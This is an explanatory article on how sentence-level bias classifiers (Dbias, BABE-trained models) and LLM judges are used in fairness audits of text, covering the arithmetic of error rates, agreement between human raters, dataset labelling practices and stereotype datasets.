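# Sentence-level bias classifiers and section-level LLM judges in fairness audits

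## The two instruments and the arithmetic of their errors

A fairness audit of text systematically checks whether a body of writing, such as news articles, encyclopedia entries or chatbot responses, treats people, groups or political sides unequally. There is usually too much text for anyone to read, so auditors leave most of the reading to software, mostly of two kinds. A sentence classifier is a small language model trained on labelled examples to mark single sentences as biased or unbiased. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that rates a passage according to written instructions. Both make mistakes, and some patterns of mistake produce an apparent difference between two groups where none exists.

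### What an audit tries to establish

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes the general form of such audits, in which the auditor uses labels such as race or sex to compare outcomes and error rates across groups. In an audit of text, the outcome is a property of the writing, such as the share of sentences about each group that contain a slur or a stereotype.

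The word "bias" covers two things here. Biased wording is bias that a reader can see in a single text. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) gives "Women are weak" as a plain case. Group disparity is a systematic difference between texts about, or written for, different groups, and each text may look harmless by itself. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took care notes on 617 older people in London, made a gender-swapped copy of each, and had four language models summarise both versions. From the same facts, Google's Gemma model described an 84-year-old Mr. Smith as having a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, but described Mrs. Smith as independent "despite her limitations". Someone who saw only Mrs. Smith's summary would find nothing to object to. The disparity is visible when the two summaries are compared, or in word counts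 over the whole collection, where Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

Both instruments usually score one text at a time. An auditor can still use them to study disparity by comparing each group's average score, but only if the score picks up the property that differs. A classifier trained to spot stereotypes would probably flag neither Mr. nor Mrs. Smith's summary, so both would score zero and the audit would show no disparity.

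### How a sentence classifier works

Most sentence classifiers are encoders, language models that convert a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. The best known is Google's BERT, from 2018, and RoBERTa is a version of it with an improved training recipe. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller copy of BERT with half the layers, trained to reproduce the original's output probabilities. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 110 million for the standard BERT, runs 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's score on a general test of language understanding. Auditors can run models of this size on a large archive with ordinary hardware, which explains much of their appeal.

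A pretrained encoder has learned general patterns of language but has no category for bias. To give it one, researchers collect sentences and have people label each as biased (1) or unbiased (0). They then add a classification layer, a small set of extra weights that turns the encoder's output into one score per label. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) gave this layer the encoder's output for a special marker at the start of the text and used that output as a summary of the whole input. Training goes through the labelled sentences a few times, adjusting the weights to move the scores towards the human labels. Banik and colleagues used up to three passes, while the example in Hugging Face's *Text classification* guide, which trains DistilBERT to sort film reviews, uses two.

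The trained classifier gives each new sentence a raw score for each label, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The sentence gets the label with the higher probability, which with two labels means a threshold of 0.5. An auditor can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms and more misses, or lower it for the reverse.

The model learns what counts as biased from the labellers' marks on its training sentences, without being given a definition. A probability of 0.97 means that a sentence closely resembles training sentences that people marked as biased, but it is weak evidence of how severe the bias is. *HierBias* (2026) describes fine-tuning on labelled collections as the dominant approach to sentence-level bias detection. Dbias, a DistilBERT classifier for news, is a typical example.

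### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no labelled training sentences. The auditor writes a rubric that defines bias and sets a scale, puts it in the prompt with the passage, and asks for a rating, usually with a short explanation. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to score other models' written reasoning on a five-level scale of bias. They then converted the ratings to yes or no using a threshold, so the threshold problem applies here too. The reference labels came from a larger LLM rather than from people, so the judge's published score measures how well one model agrees with another.

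A judge's definition of bias is at least explicit, and changing it can change the results a great deal, though the effect depends on the kind of text. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) includes a written rule that tells the judge to treat a sentence as unbiased if it repeats a stereotype in order to reject it, as in "These people say that being around Muslims can be stressful, that's ridiculous." The paper tests OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without its rules on five datasets. On a collection of social media posts, the rules raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.8% and cut the share of posts wrongly flagged from 40.4% to 5.6%. On another collection, from the social network Gab, accuracy also rose, but the share wrongly flagged stayed at about 16%.

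Smaller design choices also affect a judge's ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 judge designs, and had each design rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. After conversion to a common seven-point scale, the average design was only 0.11 points from the average human rating. But judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because a zero in the middle reads as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. More detailed prompts improved toxicity ratings but made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. The choice of model caused the most variation, so two audits with the same rubric can disagree just because they used different models.

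### The unit of judgment

Model size and unit of judgment are separate choices, though auditors often pair small models with single sentences and large models with whole passages. The unit of judgment is the stretch of text that receives one label, and it may be a word span, a sentence, a section, an article or a pair of answers. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) applied an emotion classifier of 82 million parameters to full articles. *HierBias* reports a project in which LLMs labelled 48,000 single sentences. Researchers then trained small classifiers on those labels, and the classifiers outperformed the LLMs that had supplied them.

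Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges also rated single sentences, so they can be compared fairly directly with a sentence-level classifier. Detoxify, a classifier built on BERT, underrated toxicity by 1.03 points on the seven-point scale, while the LLM judges were off by 0.16 points on average. The way Detoxify's output was converted to that scale may explain some of the gap. Detoxify outputs the probability that a text is toxic, and when that probability is converted to a severity rating, a text that is probably mildly rude can get the same score as one that is possibly vicious.

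An auditor can also combine sentence results into article-level ones, by averaging sentence scores over an article or by counting the articles with at least one flagged sentence. Scoring a whole article directly is harder with encoders because they limit the length of the input. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual code, including Hugging Face's example, cuts off the rest, so an "article-level" score may describe only the opening paragraphs.

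The same instrument can give different results when the unit of text changes. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), an audit of the news site Nation.Cymru, ran a small bias classifier on the text around each mention of a political party. It tried windows of zero, one and two sentences on either side of the mention, and the wider windows produced more flags from the same articles. The audit then gave single mentions to an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to work out who was attacking whom, a task that a small sentiment model had failed at. In "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", for example, the party Plaid Cymru is the speaker, not the target of the harsh word. This task required a more capable model but no additional text. Detecting informational bias, which is slant carried by the choice of facts, does require more text, because the evidence may lie outside any one sentence.

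### From flags to rates

Two numbers describe how an instrument errs. Sensitivity is the share of biased texts that it flags. Specificity is the share of unbiased texts that it leaves unflagged. In practice, a text counts as biased if human labellers judged it so, and the auditor measures both numbers by comparing the instrument's output with their labels on a sample called a calibration set.

Let p be the true share of biased texts in a collection. Flags come from two places: biased texts that the instrument catches, and clean texts that it flags by mistake. Hence

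flag rate = p·sens + (1 − p)(1 − spec)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how an LLM judge's errors distort the rate it reports, and the same arithmetic applies to sentence classifiers. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.95, and 50 of 1,000 sentences are biased. The instrument flags 40 of the 50 biased sentences and about 48 of the 950 clean ones. The flag rate is therefore 8.8%, although the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the flags are wrong. Lee and colleagues also derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, (1 − spec)/(2 − sens − spec), which is 20% here. The instrument overestimates the amount of bias when the true rate is below 20% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 20%.

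Audits mostly compare groups, though, and there the arithmetic is kinder, provided that the error rates are the same for both. The false alarms then subtract out, leaving

gap in flag rates = (true gap) × (sens + spec − 1)

The factor on the right is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that flags at random. With the error rates above it is 0.75, so if 20% of the texts about one group and 10% of those about another are biased, the audit reports 20% and 12.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5 but keeps its direction, and in that sense the common claim that errors cancel out in a comparison is true.

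If an instrument's error rates differ between groups, an audit can report a disparity where none exists. For example, if two groups' texts contain no bias and the instrument has a specificity of 0.95 for one group and 0.85 for the other, the flag rates will be 5% and 15%. The audit would then report a threefold disparity caused entirely by the instrument.

This can easily happen if a classifier reacts to a group's name, dialect or usual topics. Before the main analysis, for example, Rickman found that one of the three sentiment models under consideration, a DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to male and female versions of otherwise identical care notes, and dropped it. The check takes little work, and it is hard to see why any audit of group differences should skip it. But passing it guarantees little. The two remaining models' scores on the summaries had a correlation of only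 0.09, so they were plainly measuring different things.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that unequal errors can reverse a result. The example concerns exam answers rather than bias, but the formula is the same. Two LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. The judges' Youden's J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

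If an auditor knows the error rates, solving the flag-rate formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

p = (flag rate + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a realistic set of numbers. It used an LLM to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The LLM correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With those values, the correction changes a flag rate of 10% to about 8.1%. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the study had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, an assumption it describes as plausible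 but untested.

In a fairness audit, the same assumption would be that the instrument errs equally for every group, which is what is in doubt. In Fiedler's biology case, applying one shared correction to both models made the estimates worse, moving them to 33.0 and 21.8 points in the wrong direction. It is safer to measure the error rates separately for each group, but that costs money. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, narrowing the uncertainty interval for a single group to below 10 points takes about 200 human-labelled items. The number of items needed rises as J approaches zero.

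No correction can make up for an instrument that misses almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that looked for defects in the work of automated transaction agents. Its sensitivity was about 0.2, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. When such a judge has a flag rate near zero, there may still be a great many defects. According to the paper, a corrected rate would give no more than an order of magnitude, because the figure of 0.2 came from counting patterns of defect, while the flags applied to single turns of a conversation.

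Converting sentence flags into section labels can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each clean sentence 5% of the time, independently, and an auditor counts a section as biased if it contains any flagged sentence. The probability that a clean section of 30 sentences contains no flags is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 0.21. Specificity therefore falls from 0.95 for sentences to about 0.21 for sections, and about 79% of clean sections are wrongly counted as biased. For clean sections of 10 sentences the figure is about 40%, so an outlet with longer sections will look more biased for that reason alone. Real errors are not independent, since a word that triggers one false flag will probably trigger another a few lines later, and this clustering lowers the section error rates somewhat. Averaging the sentence scores avoids the build-up but dilutes one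 truly biased sentence among 29 clean ones.

### Measuring agreement with people

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree about bias. Raw percent agreement makes this disagreement look small, because most items are clearly unbiased. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 items, as follows.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag |
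|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 4 | 6 |
| First rater does not flag | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 items out of 100, which sounds good. But two raters who each flagged 10% of items at random would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value fits the table, in which the second rater flagged only four of the ten items the first had flagged. A second rater who flagged nothing would have agreed with the first on 90 items, but kappa would have been 0.

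Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the table above it also comes to about 0.33. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a numerical scale, it can also count a 5 against a 6 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

Published values for agreement between human raters suggest an upper limit on the agreement to expect from either instrument. Three researchers on Banik and colleagues' team sorted news posts about the Israel–Gaza war into seven categories, including bias against either side, and reached kappas of 0.65 to 0.68. An OpenAI GPT model without guidelines reached 0.338 against their agreed labels. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's survey, alpha for agreement between people was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

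Their LLM judges scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on toxicity, but these scores aren't directly comparable with the human figure of 0.68. The 0.68 measures agreement between individuals, while the judges' scores measure agreement with the average of 15 people, in which individual quirks have largely cancelled out. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern with bias scores, where human raters had trouble scoring single items consistently and the LLM judge behaved much like the average rater. Anyone claiming that an instrument "agrees with humans" should therefore say whether they mean an average or an individual, and which people. The Nation.Cymru audit reports 92% agreement, uncorrected for chance, between Claude and one human, the audit's author, on 50 mentions. Most studies offer less validation than that. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent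 count of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

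## A DistilBERT classifier trained on news: Dbias and its successors

Dbias is a free Python package that looks for biased wording in news text and suggests replacements. Raza, Reji and Ding (2022) built it to clean up articles before other systems, such as news recommenders, are trained on them. Its first component is a DistilBERT sentence classifier called d4data/bias-detection-model, which is also available separately on Hugging Face and has had about 30,000 downloads there in a single month. Anyone can use the classifier in a fairness audit without the rest of the package, so it matters what it learned to recognise.

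### Detect, locate, mask, rewrite

The running example in the Dbias paper is a newspaper headline, "Don't buy the pseudo-scientific hype about tornadoes and climate change". The detector labels the headline biased. A second model, built on RoBERTa, then marks "pseudo-scientific hype" as the biased wording. It adapts named entity recognition, a technique for finding the names of people and places in text. The package replaces the marked words with blanks, and a BERT model fills them one at a time with words that fit the rest of the sentence. The package then runs the best few candidates through the detector and keeps a rewrite if its probability of bias is below 0.5, or at least lower than before.

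The result is "Don't buy the information about tornadoes and climate change". The loaded phrase is gone, but the sentence is still an instruction to disbelieve something, and it is now less clear what. This isn't surprising, because the BERT model selects words that are likely in context and has no instruction to be neutral. The pipeline does worse on a headline about the singer Billie Eilish apologising for mouthing an anti-Asian slur. It blanks out "mouthing" and "derogatory term", the words that describe the offence the headline reports.

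Errors also accumulate along the chain. *An Approach to Ensure Fairness in News Articles* (Raza, Reji and colleagues, 2022), a shorter workshop paper on the same package, reports that the detector finds 74% of biased sentences and the word-locating model finds 65% of biased words. If the two models' misses are independent, only about half of the biased words reach the masking step. The main paper estimates that Dbias roughly halves the bias in an article, but it measures this with the detector's own probabilities, which the package also uses to select rewrites. The papers promise only text that is unbiased "or at least less biased", while the package's download page (Reji and Raza, *Dbias*) describes the output as "free from bias".

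### One detector, two accuracies

Reji and Raza give the detector's settings in its model card, *bias-detection-model*, a short description shared with the model. They started from the standard DistilBERT that ignores capital letters and trained it for 30 passes over the data, in batches of 16 sentences, with a learning rate of 0.00005. Accuracy was 76.97% on the training sentences and 62.00% on validation sentences, which developers hold back to test a model on new material.

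The papers give much better figures. The workshop paper reports a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 77%, a recall (sensitivity) of 74% and an F1 score of 75%. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low. The main paper reports almost the same F1 and an accuracy of 77.6%, which is close to the card's training figure and far from its validation figure. Both papers describe 10 training passes rather than 30, so they may be reporting on a different version of the model. The card describes the version that people download, so its 62% is the safer starting point for an auditor.

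The card also lists the model's loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. It is largest for confident mistakes. Under the usual formula, a model that gave every sentence a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. The detector's loss was 0.45 on training sentences and 0.96 on new ones. Its probabilities on new text were therefore worse than a constant 0.5, even though its labels were right more often than not. Thirty passes through the training data probably made it overconfident. An auditor therefore has little reason to read much into the difference between scores of 0.80 and 0.97.

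If a detector with 62% accuracy has equal sensitivity and specificity, both are 0.62 and Youden's J is 0.62 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. By the flag-rate formula, the measured gap between two groups is then about a quarter of the true gap. If 40% of the sentences about one group are biased and 20% of those about another, the detector flags 47.6% and 42.8%. The 20-point gap becomes 4.8 points, and an auditor would need about 21 times as many sentences to establish it with the same confidence. The error in absolute rates can be even larger. In a collection where 5% of sentences are biased, the detector would flag 39% of all sentences, and about nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

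The assumption of equal error rates matters because accuracy alone doesn't determine J when one label is more common than the other. The main paper's data has about 10,000 biased and 7,000 unbiased labels, so labeling every sentence biased would give 59% accuracy, only three points below the detector's, with a J of zero. If the detector also tended to label sentences biased and caught 80% of the biased ones, its specificity would have to be about 0.36 to produce an accuracy of 62%, and J would fall to 0.16. But the precision, recall and accuracy in the main paper together imply a specificity of about 0.77 and a J of 0.55, which would preserve more than half of the gap. To find out which J applies to their own text, an auditor needs a calibration set drawn from it.

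### What the crowdworkers marked

The labels come from *MBIC* (Media Bias Including Characteristics; Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 1,700 sentences from about 1,000 articles in eight US outlets, from AlterNet and HuffPost on the left to Breitbart and Fox News on the right. The articles covered 14 topics, including ten contentious ones such as abortion, immigration and vaccines. The researchers picked the sentences by hand as examples of media bias. They took most of the biased sentences from partisan outlets and used the centrist outlets, Reuters and USA Today, mainly as a source of unbiased ones.

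Because of that selection, bias is far more common in MBIC than in ordinary news, and it is correlated with partisan outlets. A classifier trained on MBIC can therefore do fairly well by recognising how partisan outlets write, or what they write about, without learning anything about slant itself.

Ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged each sentence. They first read instructions with examples of media bias and had to pass a check question. They saw only the sentence itself, and they highlighted any words or phrases that induced bias, then marked the sentence as biased or impartial, and finally as opinionated, factual or mixed. Workers earned a small bonus for each word they highlighted that someone else had also highlighted and paid a small penalty for each word that nobody else had, which rewarded guessing what other people would find biased.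 Each sentence got the label that more than half of the workers chose, and the 149 sentences without a majority got no label.

Agreement among the workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.21. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) gives the politics of the 784 workers as 44.3% left-leaning, 29.1% centre and 26.7% right-leaning. Agreement was higher among workers with similar politics, especially liberals. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences in what readers of different politics see as slanted, rather than carelessness. Spinde and colleagues had set out to record these differences.

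The low agreement also changes how the detector's 62% should be interpreted. The main Dbias paper describes MBIC as having 17,000 annotated sentences, which looks like the 1,700 sentences counted once for each of their ten ratings. If so, the detector was learning to predict individual workers' ratings. With a kappa of 0.21 and 59% of ratings "biased", two workers chosen at random would agree about 62% of the time. The detector would then have matched a worker about as often as another worker did, which is respectable on such noisy labels, and a J of 0.24 would understate how well it matches the majority view. The papers' higher scores would also be in doubt, because a random split of 17,000 ratings would put nearly every test sentence in the training set too, and the main paper says only that it split the data into training and test sets.

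### Loaded wording and unfair treatment

MBIC's crowdworkers were looking for slanted news wording, although the main paper presents Dbias as a tool against biases of gender, race, age and disability, and the detector finds "bias and fairness" in sentences, according to its model card. The paper's biased examples prominently feature words from political fights, such as "radical", "slammed" and "rage-tweeting". Under MBIC's instructions, a sentence in which one senator slams another's disastrous budget should be labeled "biased", even though it involves no demographic group.

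A sentence can also be unfair without using slanted words. The main paper gives "Apply if you are a recent graduate" as one example of age bias. The words are neutral, and the unfairness lies in whom the advertisement discourages from applying. Someone checking news sentences for slanted words would have no reason to mark it. Raza and colleagues added biased words to MBIC, some of them from research on gendered wording in job advertisements, but they describe adding these to the lists of biased words, not relabelling the sentences used to train the detector.

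Even when a flagged sentence concerns a group, the label doesn't show whether the slant is for or against that group. The sample sentence on the detector's model card is about an art exhibit that invited visitors to throw rubbish at a vacuuming Ivanka Trump lookalike. The writer accuses feminists of hypocrisy for reducing her to a sexual stereotype. The tone is hostile to feminists, but the complaint is about the sexist treatment of a woman. "Biased" is a reasonable label for the wording, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether the sentence is evidence that news is biased against women.

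This matters because MBIC covers gender, immigration and white nationalism. The detector will probably flag many sentences on those topics, and an auditor who sorts flags by the group mentioned will find high rates for immigrants. Those rates could be accurate as a measure of heated writing about immigration, but they would include both sentences that attack immigrants and sentences that attack a politician for attacking immigrants.

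The main paper's fairness test mixes up the two ideas. It uses the disparate impact ratio from employment law, which divides the share of a disadvantaged group who get a job by the share of an advantaged group who do. A value below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Dbias raised the ratio from 0.702 to 1.012, which the paper presents as a move to balance. However, the paper treats the label "biased" as the positive outcome, where hiring would use getting the job, so 0.702 literally means that text linked to the disadvantaged groups was *less* likely to carry the label. The paper is also unclear about whose groups it compares. It lists age, gender and education among the data columns that describe the *annotators*, but says elsewhere that it worked out group biases from the sentences. Under either reading, the ratio doesn't measure whether news articles treat women or older people worse than others.

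### Trained raters: the BABE dataset

In *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias*, Spinde (2021) concludes that crowdworkers struggle with the concept of media bias even when they have detailed instructions. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) replaced the crowd-labelled MBIC dataset with BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts) in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, using MBIC's 1,700 sentences and 2,000 new ones.

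The experts were master's students with high grades and at least six months' experience with media bias. The researchers trained them to tell bias from merely polarising language and to set aside their political views. During each rater's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss labels, and raters had to justify theirs. The team discarded one person's work because of these discussions. Eight raters labelled the MBIC sentences, and five of them also labelled the rest. They labelled about 40 sentences an hour, and the total cost was around €10,000. Each of the 3,700 sentences received the label chosen by a majority of five raters. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40.

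MBIC had crowdworkers label 1,700 sentences for bias, and BABE put the same question about the same sentences to eight experts. The crowdworkers labelled 59.88% of the sentences biased, and the experts 43.88%. The crowdworkers' labels also yielded more than twice as many biased words (3,283 against 1,530), although the two datasets used different cut-offs for counting a word as biased. A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' labels will therefore tend to flag more text than one trained on the experts' labels, and two audits could report quite different amounts of bias in the same newspaper for that reason alone.

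Spinde and colleagues say the expert labels are better, and the higher agreement is some evidence for this. Selection, training and discussion raised alpha from 0.21 to 0.39 on the shared sentences. But people who learn from the same guidelines and meet every week will agree more whether or not their labels are more accurate, because they have learned a common convention. The experts' convention is probably the better choice for an auditor who wants a consistent standard of neutral wording, while someone who wants to know how the public perceives an article might reasonably prefer the crowd's labels.

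Classifiers scored higher with BABE's cleaner labels. Spinde and colleagues trained several models on BABE using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, rotating until every part has been tested. DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.777, BERT 0.789 and RoBERTa 0.799. These scores average the F1 of the two classes, which are almost equal in size, so they should be close to plain accuracy. An older program using hand-made word lists and grammatical features scored 0.569. The models stopped improving after three or four passes through the training data, whereas the Dbias card lists 30. The Dbias detector is also built on DistilBERT, so the gap between 0.777 and the detector's 62% is probably due to the labels and the training, not the size of the model.

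### Later classifiers

Researchers then tried to improve results on the same 3,700 sentences by first training models on related material. Spinde and colleagues used about 129,000 headlines, which they labelled biased or neutral according to the outlet that published them. This raised BERT's score to 0.804 but did not improve RoBERTa's. Krieger, Spinde and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News*, used 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each consisting of a biased original and an editor's neutral version. Their model, DA-RoBERTa, reached 0.814, a barely statistically significant improvement over plain RoBERTa (p = 0.049).

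In *To Bias or Not to Bias*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025) skipped the Wikipedia step and trained an ordinary English RoBERTa directly on BABE. They reported an apparently large improvement, with an F1 of 0.926 for the resulting model, bias-detector, against 0.836 for DA-RoBERTa in the same test. The *bias-detector* card, posted on Hugging Face under Ghosh's account name, himel7, lists 92.0% accuracy, 96.2% precision and 89.3% recall. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the English-only base model suited the task better and that the Wikipedia training had hurt DA-RoBERTa's performance.

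Bias-detector's 13-point gain may come from testing the model on its own training data. Spinde and colleagues had already tested an ordinary RoBERTa trained directly on BABE, which scored 0.799, and the method had hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues say that they fine-tuned the model on the full BABE dataset and then evaluated it on five folds of BABE, but they don't describe retraining it from scratch for each fold. If they didn't, the test sentences and their labels were already in its training data. Their significance tests can't rule this out, since they show only that the gap between the models isn't due to chance. *HierBias*, which used a separate test set, reports a much more plausible score for bias-detector of about 0.83, a small gain over DA-RoBERTa's 0.814.

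The same doubt applies to a result that would matter for fairness audits. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a sentence that the experts rated unbiased, which says that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has embraced the term "Democratic socialism". DA-RoBERTa flags it, apparently because of the political phrase, and bias-detector doesn't. Flagging sentences for their political terms is one source of the unequal error rates that produce false disparities. If the sentence was in bias-detector's training data, though, its correct rating is little evidence that the newer model has overcome this problem. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) also compared the two models, on a part of BABE that it treats as unseen, and the concern applies there too.

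Other systems already build on bias-detector. *AutoJourn* (2026) uses it to highlight suspect sentences in machine-written news, although bias-detector was trained on human journalism. BABE remains a standard test, and *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) still trains BERT and RoBERTa on it. Much larger models do not do much better. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) had three LLM agents debate each case without training on BABE's labels. The agents scored 0.834, and the paper reports 0.841 as the best result for a trained classifier.

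| Classifier | F1 on BABE | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.777 | Spinde and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 0.799 | Spinde and colleagues |
| DA-RoBERTa | 0.814 | Krieger and colleagues |
| bias-detector, perhaps on sentences it had seen | 0.926 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| bias-detector, separate test set | about 0.83 | *HierBias* |
| Three debating LLM agents | 0.834 | Joshi and colleagues |
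| HierBias | 0.853 | *HierBias* |

These scores come from different splits and slightly different versions of BABE, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. HierBias is supposed to benefit from the surrounding article, but Menzner and Leidner (2024) point out in *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* that BABE consists of separate sentences, so it is hard to see what context the model could have used. HierBias was also tested on only a tenth of the data, about 370 sentences, so its two-point lead over bias-detector amounts to roughly eight sentences.

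### How accurate can a classifier be when raters disagree?

Excluding the 0.926, scores have risen from about 0.80 to about 0.85 in five years. One possible reason they haven't risen more is that inconsistent labels limit how high they can go. The two classes are almost equal in size, so raters who guessed would disagree on half of the sentences. An alpha of 0.40 means that BABE's trained raters disagreed 60% as often as that, or on 30% of sentences. One rater's labels would therefore score about 70% when checked against another's.

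The answer key is the majority vote of five raters, which is more stable than one person's judgment but still depends partly on chance. On a close call, another panel of five with the same training might have voted the other way, and no classifier can predict that from the sentence. How much this limits accuracy depends on how disagreement is distributed across sentences, which can't be determined from alpha. If trained raters split 82% to 18% on every sentence, a perfect classifier would match a panel of five on 95% of sentences. If they all agreed on 40% of sentences and split evenly on the rest, it would match the panel on only 70%.

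The rate of ties in BABE gives a clue as to which extreme is closer to the truth. Raters split four-four on 9.05% of the 1,700 sentences that had eight raters. The table below compares that rate with the rates expected under both extremes and under a middle case, in which sentences range smoothly from clear to evenly split (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.75). Alpha is 0.40 in all three cases.

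| How disagreement is spread | Expected ties among eight raters | Best possible accuracy against five |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence equally disputed | 3.5% | 95% |
| Smooth range from clear to evenly split | 9.5% | 87% |
| 40% undisputed, 60% coin tosses | 16.4% | 70% |

The middle case fits well, which suggests a ceiling of around 87%. This estimate is rough because it treats each vote as an independent draw. The same five people labelled all of BABE, so a classifier that learned their shared habits could do somewhat better. Spinde and colleagues released the eight raters' labels for the MBIC sentences, and anyone could use them to check the estimate by measuring how often the labels from half the raters predict those from the other half.

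If the estimated limit is about right, the best credible classifiers are already close to it, and a score of 0.926 on new sentences would be suspicious even without the doubts about the test set. Even a classifier that reached the limit set by BABE's labels would understate gaps in an audit. With classes of equal size, an accuracy of 87% means a J of 0.74, so the classifier would report a true gap of 10 points as about 7.

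## Stereotype classifiers: how the dataset decides what counts as a stereotype

BABE's raters looked for slanted wording in news, regardless of who the news was about, so an auditor who wants to find stereotypes about groups needs a classifier trained on different examples. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known sources of such examples, began as tests for language models. Researchers later turned the test items into training labels, and some of the resulting classifiers label "Humans eat food" a stereotype.

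*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) distinguishes stereotypes, which are beliefs about a group's traits, from prejudice (negative feelings) and discrimination (unequal treatment). A stereotype therefore need not be hostile, as in "Asian people are good at math." The paper's definition covers fixed characteristics that people ascribe to individuals because of their group. Other researchers count only claims about a whole group, so many ordinary sentences are labeled differently under the two definitions.

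### Two tests for language models

StereoSet covers gender, profession, race and religion. Some of its items are sentences with a gap, such as "The Muslim man is ___", and each offers a stereotypical word ("crazy"), an anti-stereotypical word ("peaceful") and an unrelated one. Other items give an opening sentence and three possible continuations. The tester checks which option a language model assigns the highest probability. A model that consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical option than to the anti-stereotypical one has learned the stereotypes from its training text.

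CrowS-Pairs consists of about 1,500 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyping than the other. The pairs contrast a historically disadvantaged group with an advantaged one. For example, a pair might contain "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The tester checks which sentence the model scores as more likely.

Both tests depend on comparison. "The Muslim man is crazy" describes one man, and someone could write it about a real person without believing anything about Muslims in general. StereoSet's label means only that "crazy" fits the stereotype better than "peaceful" does. That is enough for comparing two probabilities, but it is a weak basis for calling the sentence a stereotype when it appears alone in a newspaper.

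### From test items to training labels

In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) merged the two tests into the Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset (MGSD), with 52,751 examples, and trained a DistilBERT classifier on it. The classifier has a stereotype label and an anti-stereotype label for each of StereoSet's four topics, plus an "unrelated" label. *Auditing Large Language Models for Enhanced Text-Based Stereotype Detection* (Wu, Bulathwela and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the dataset with 51,867 examples.

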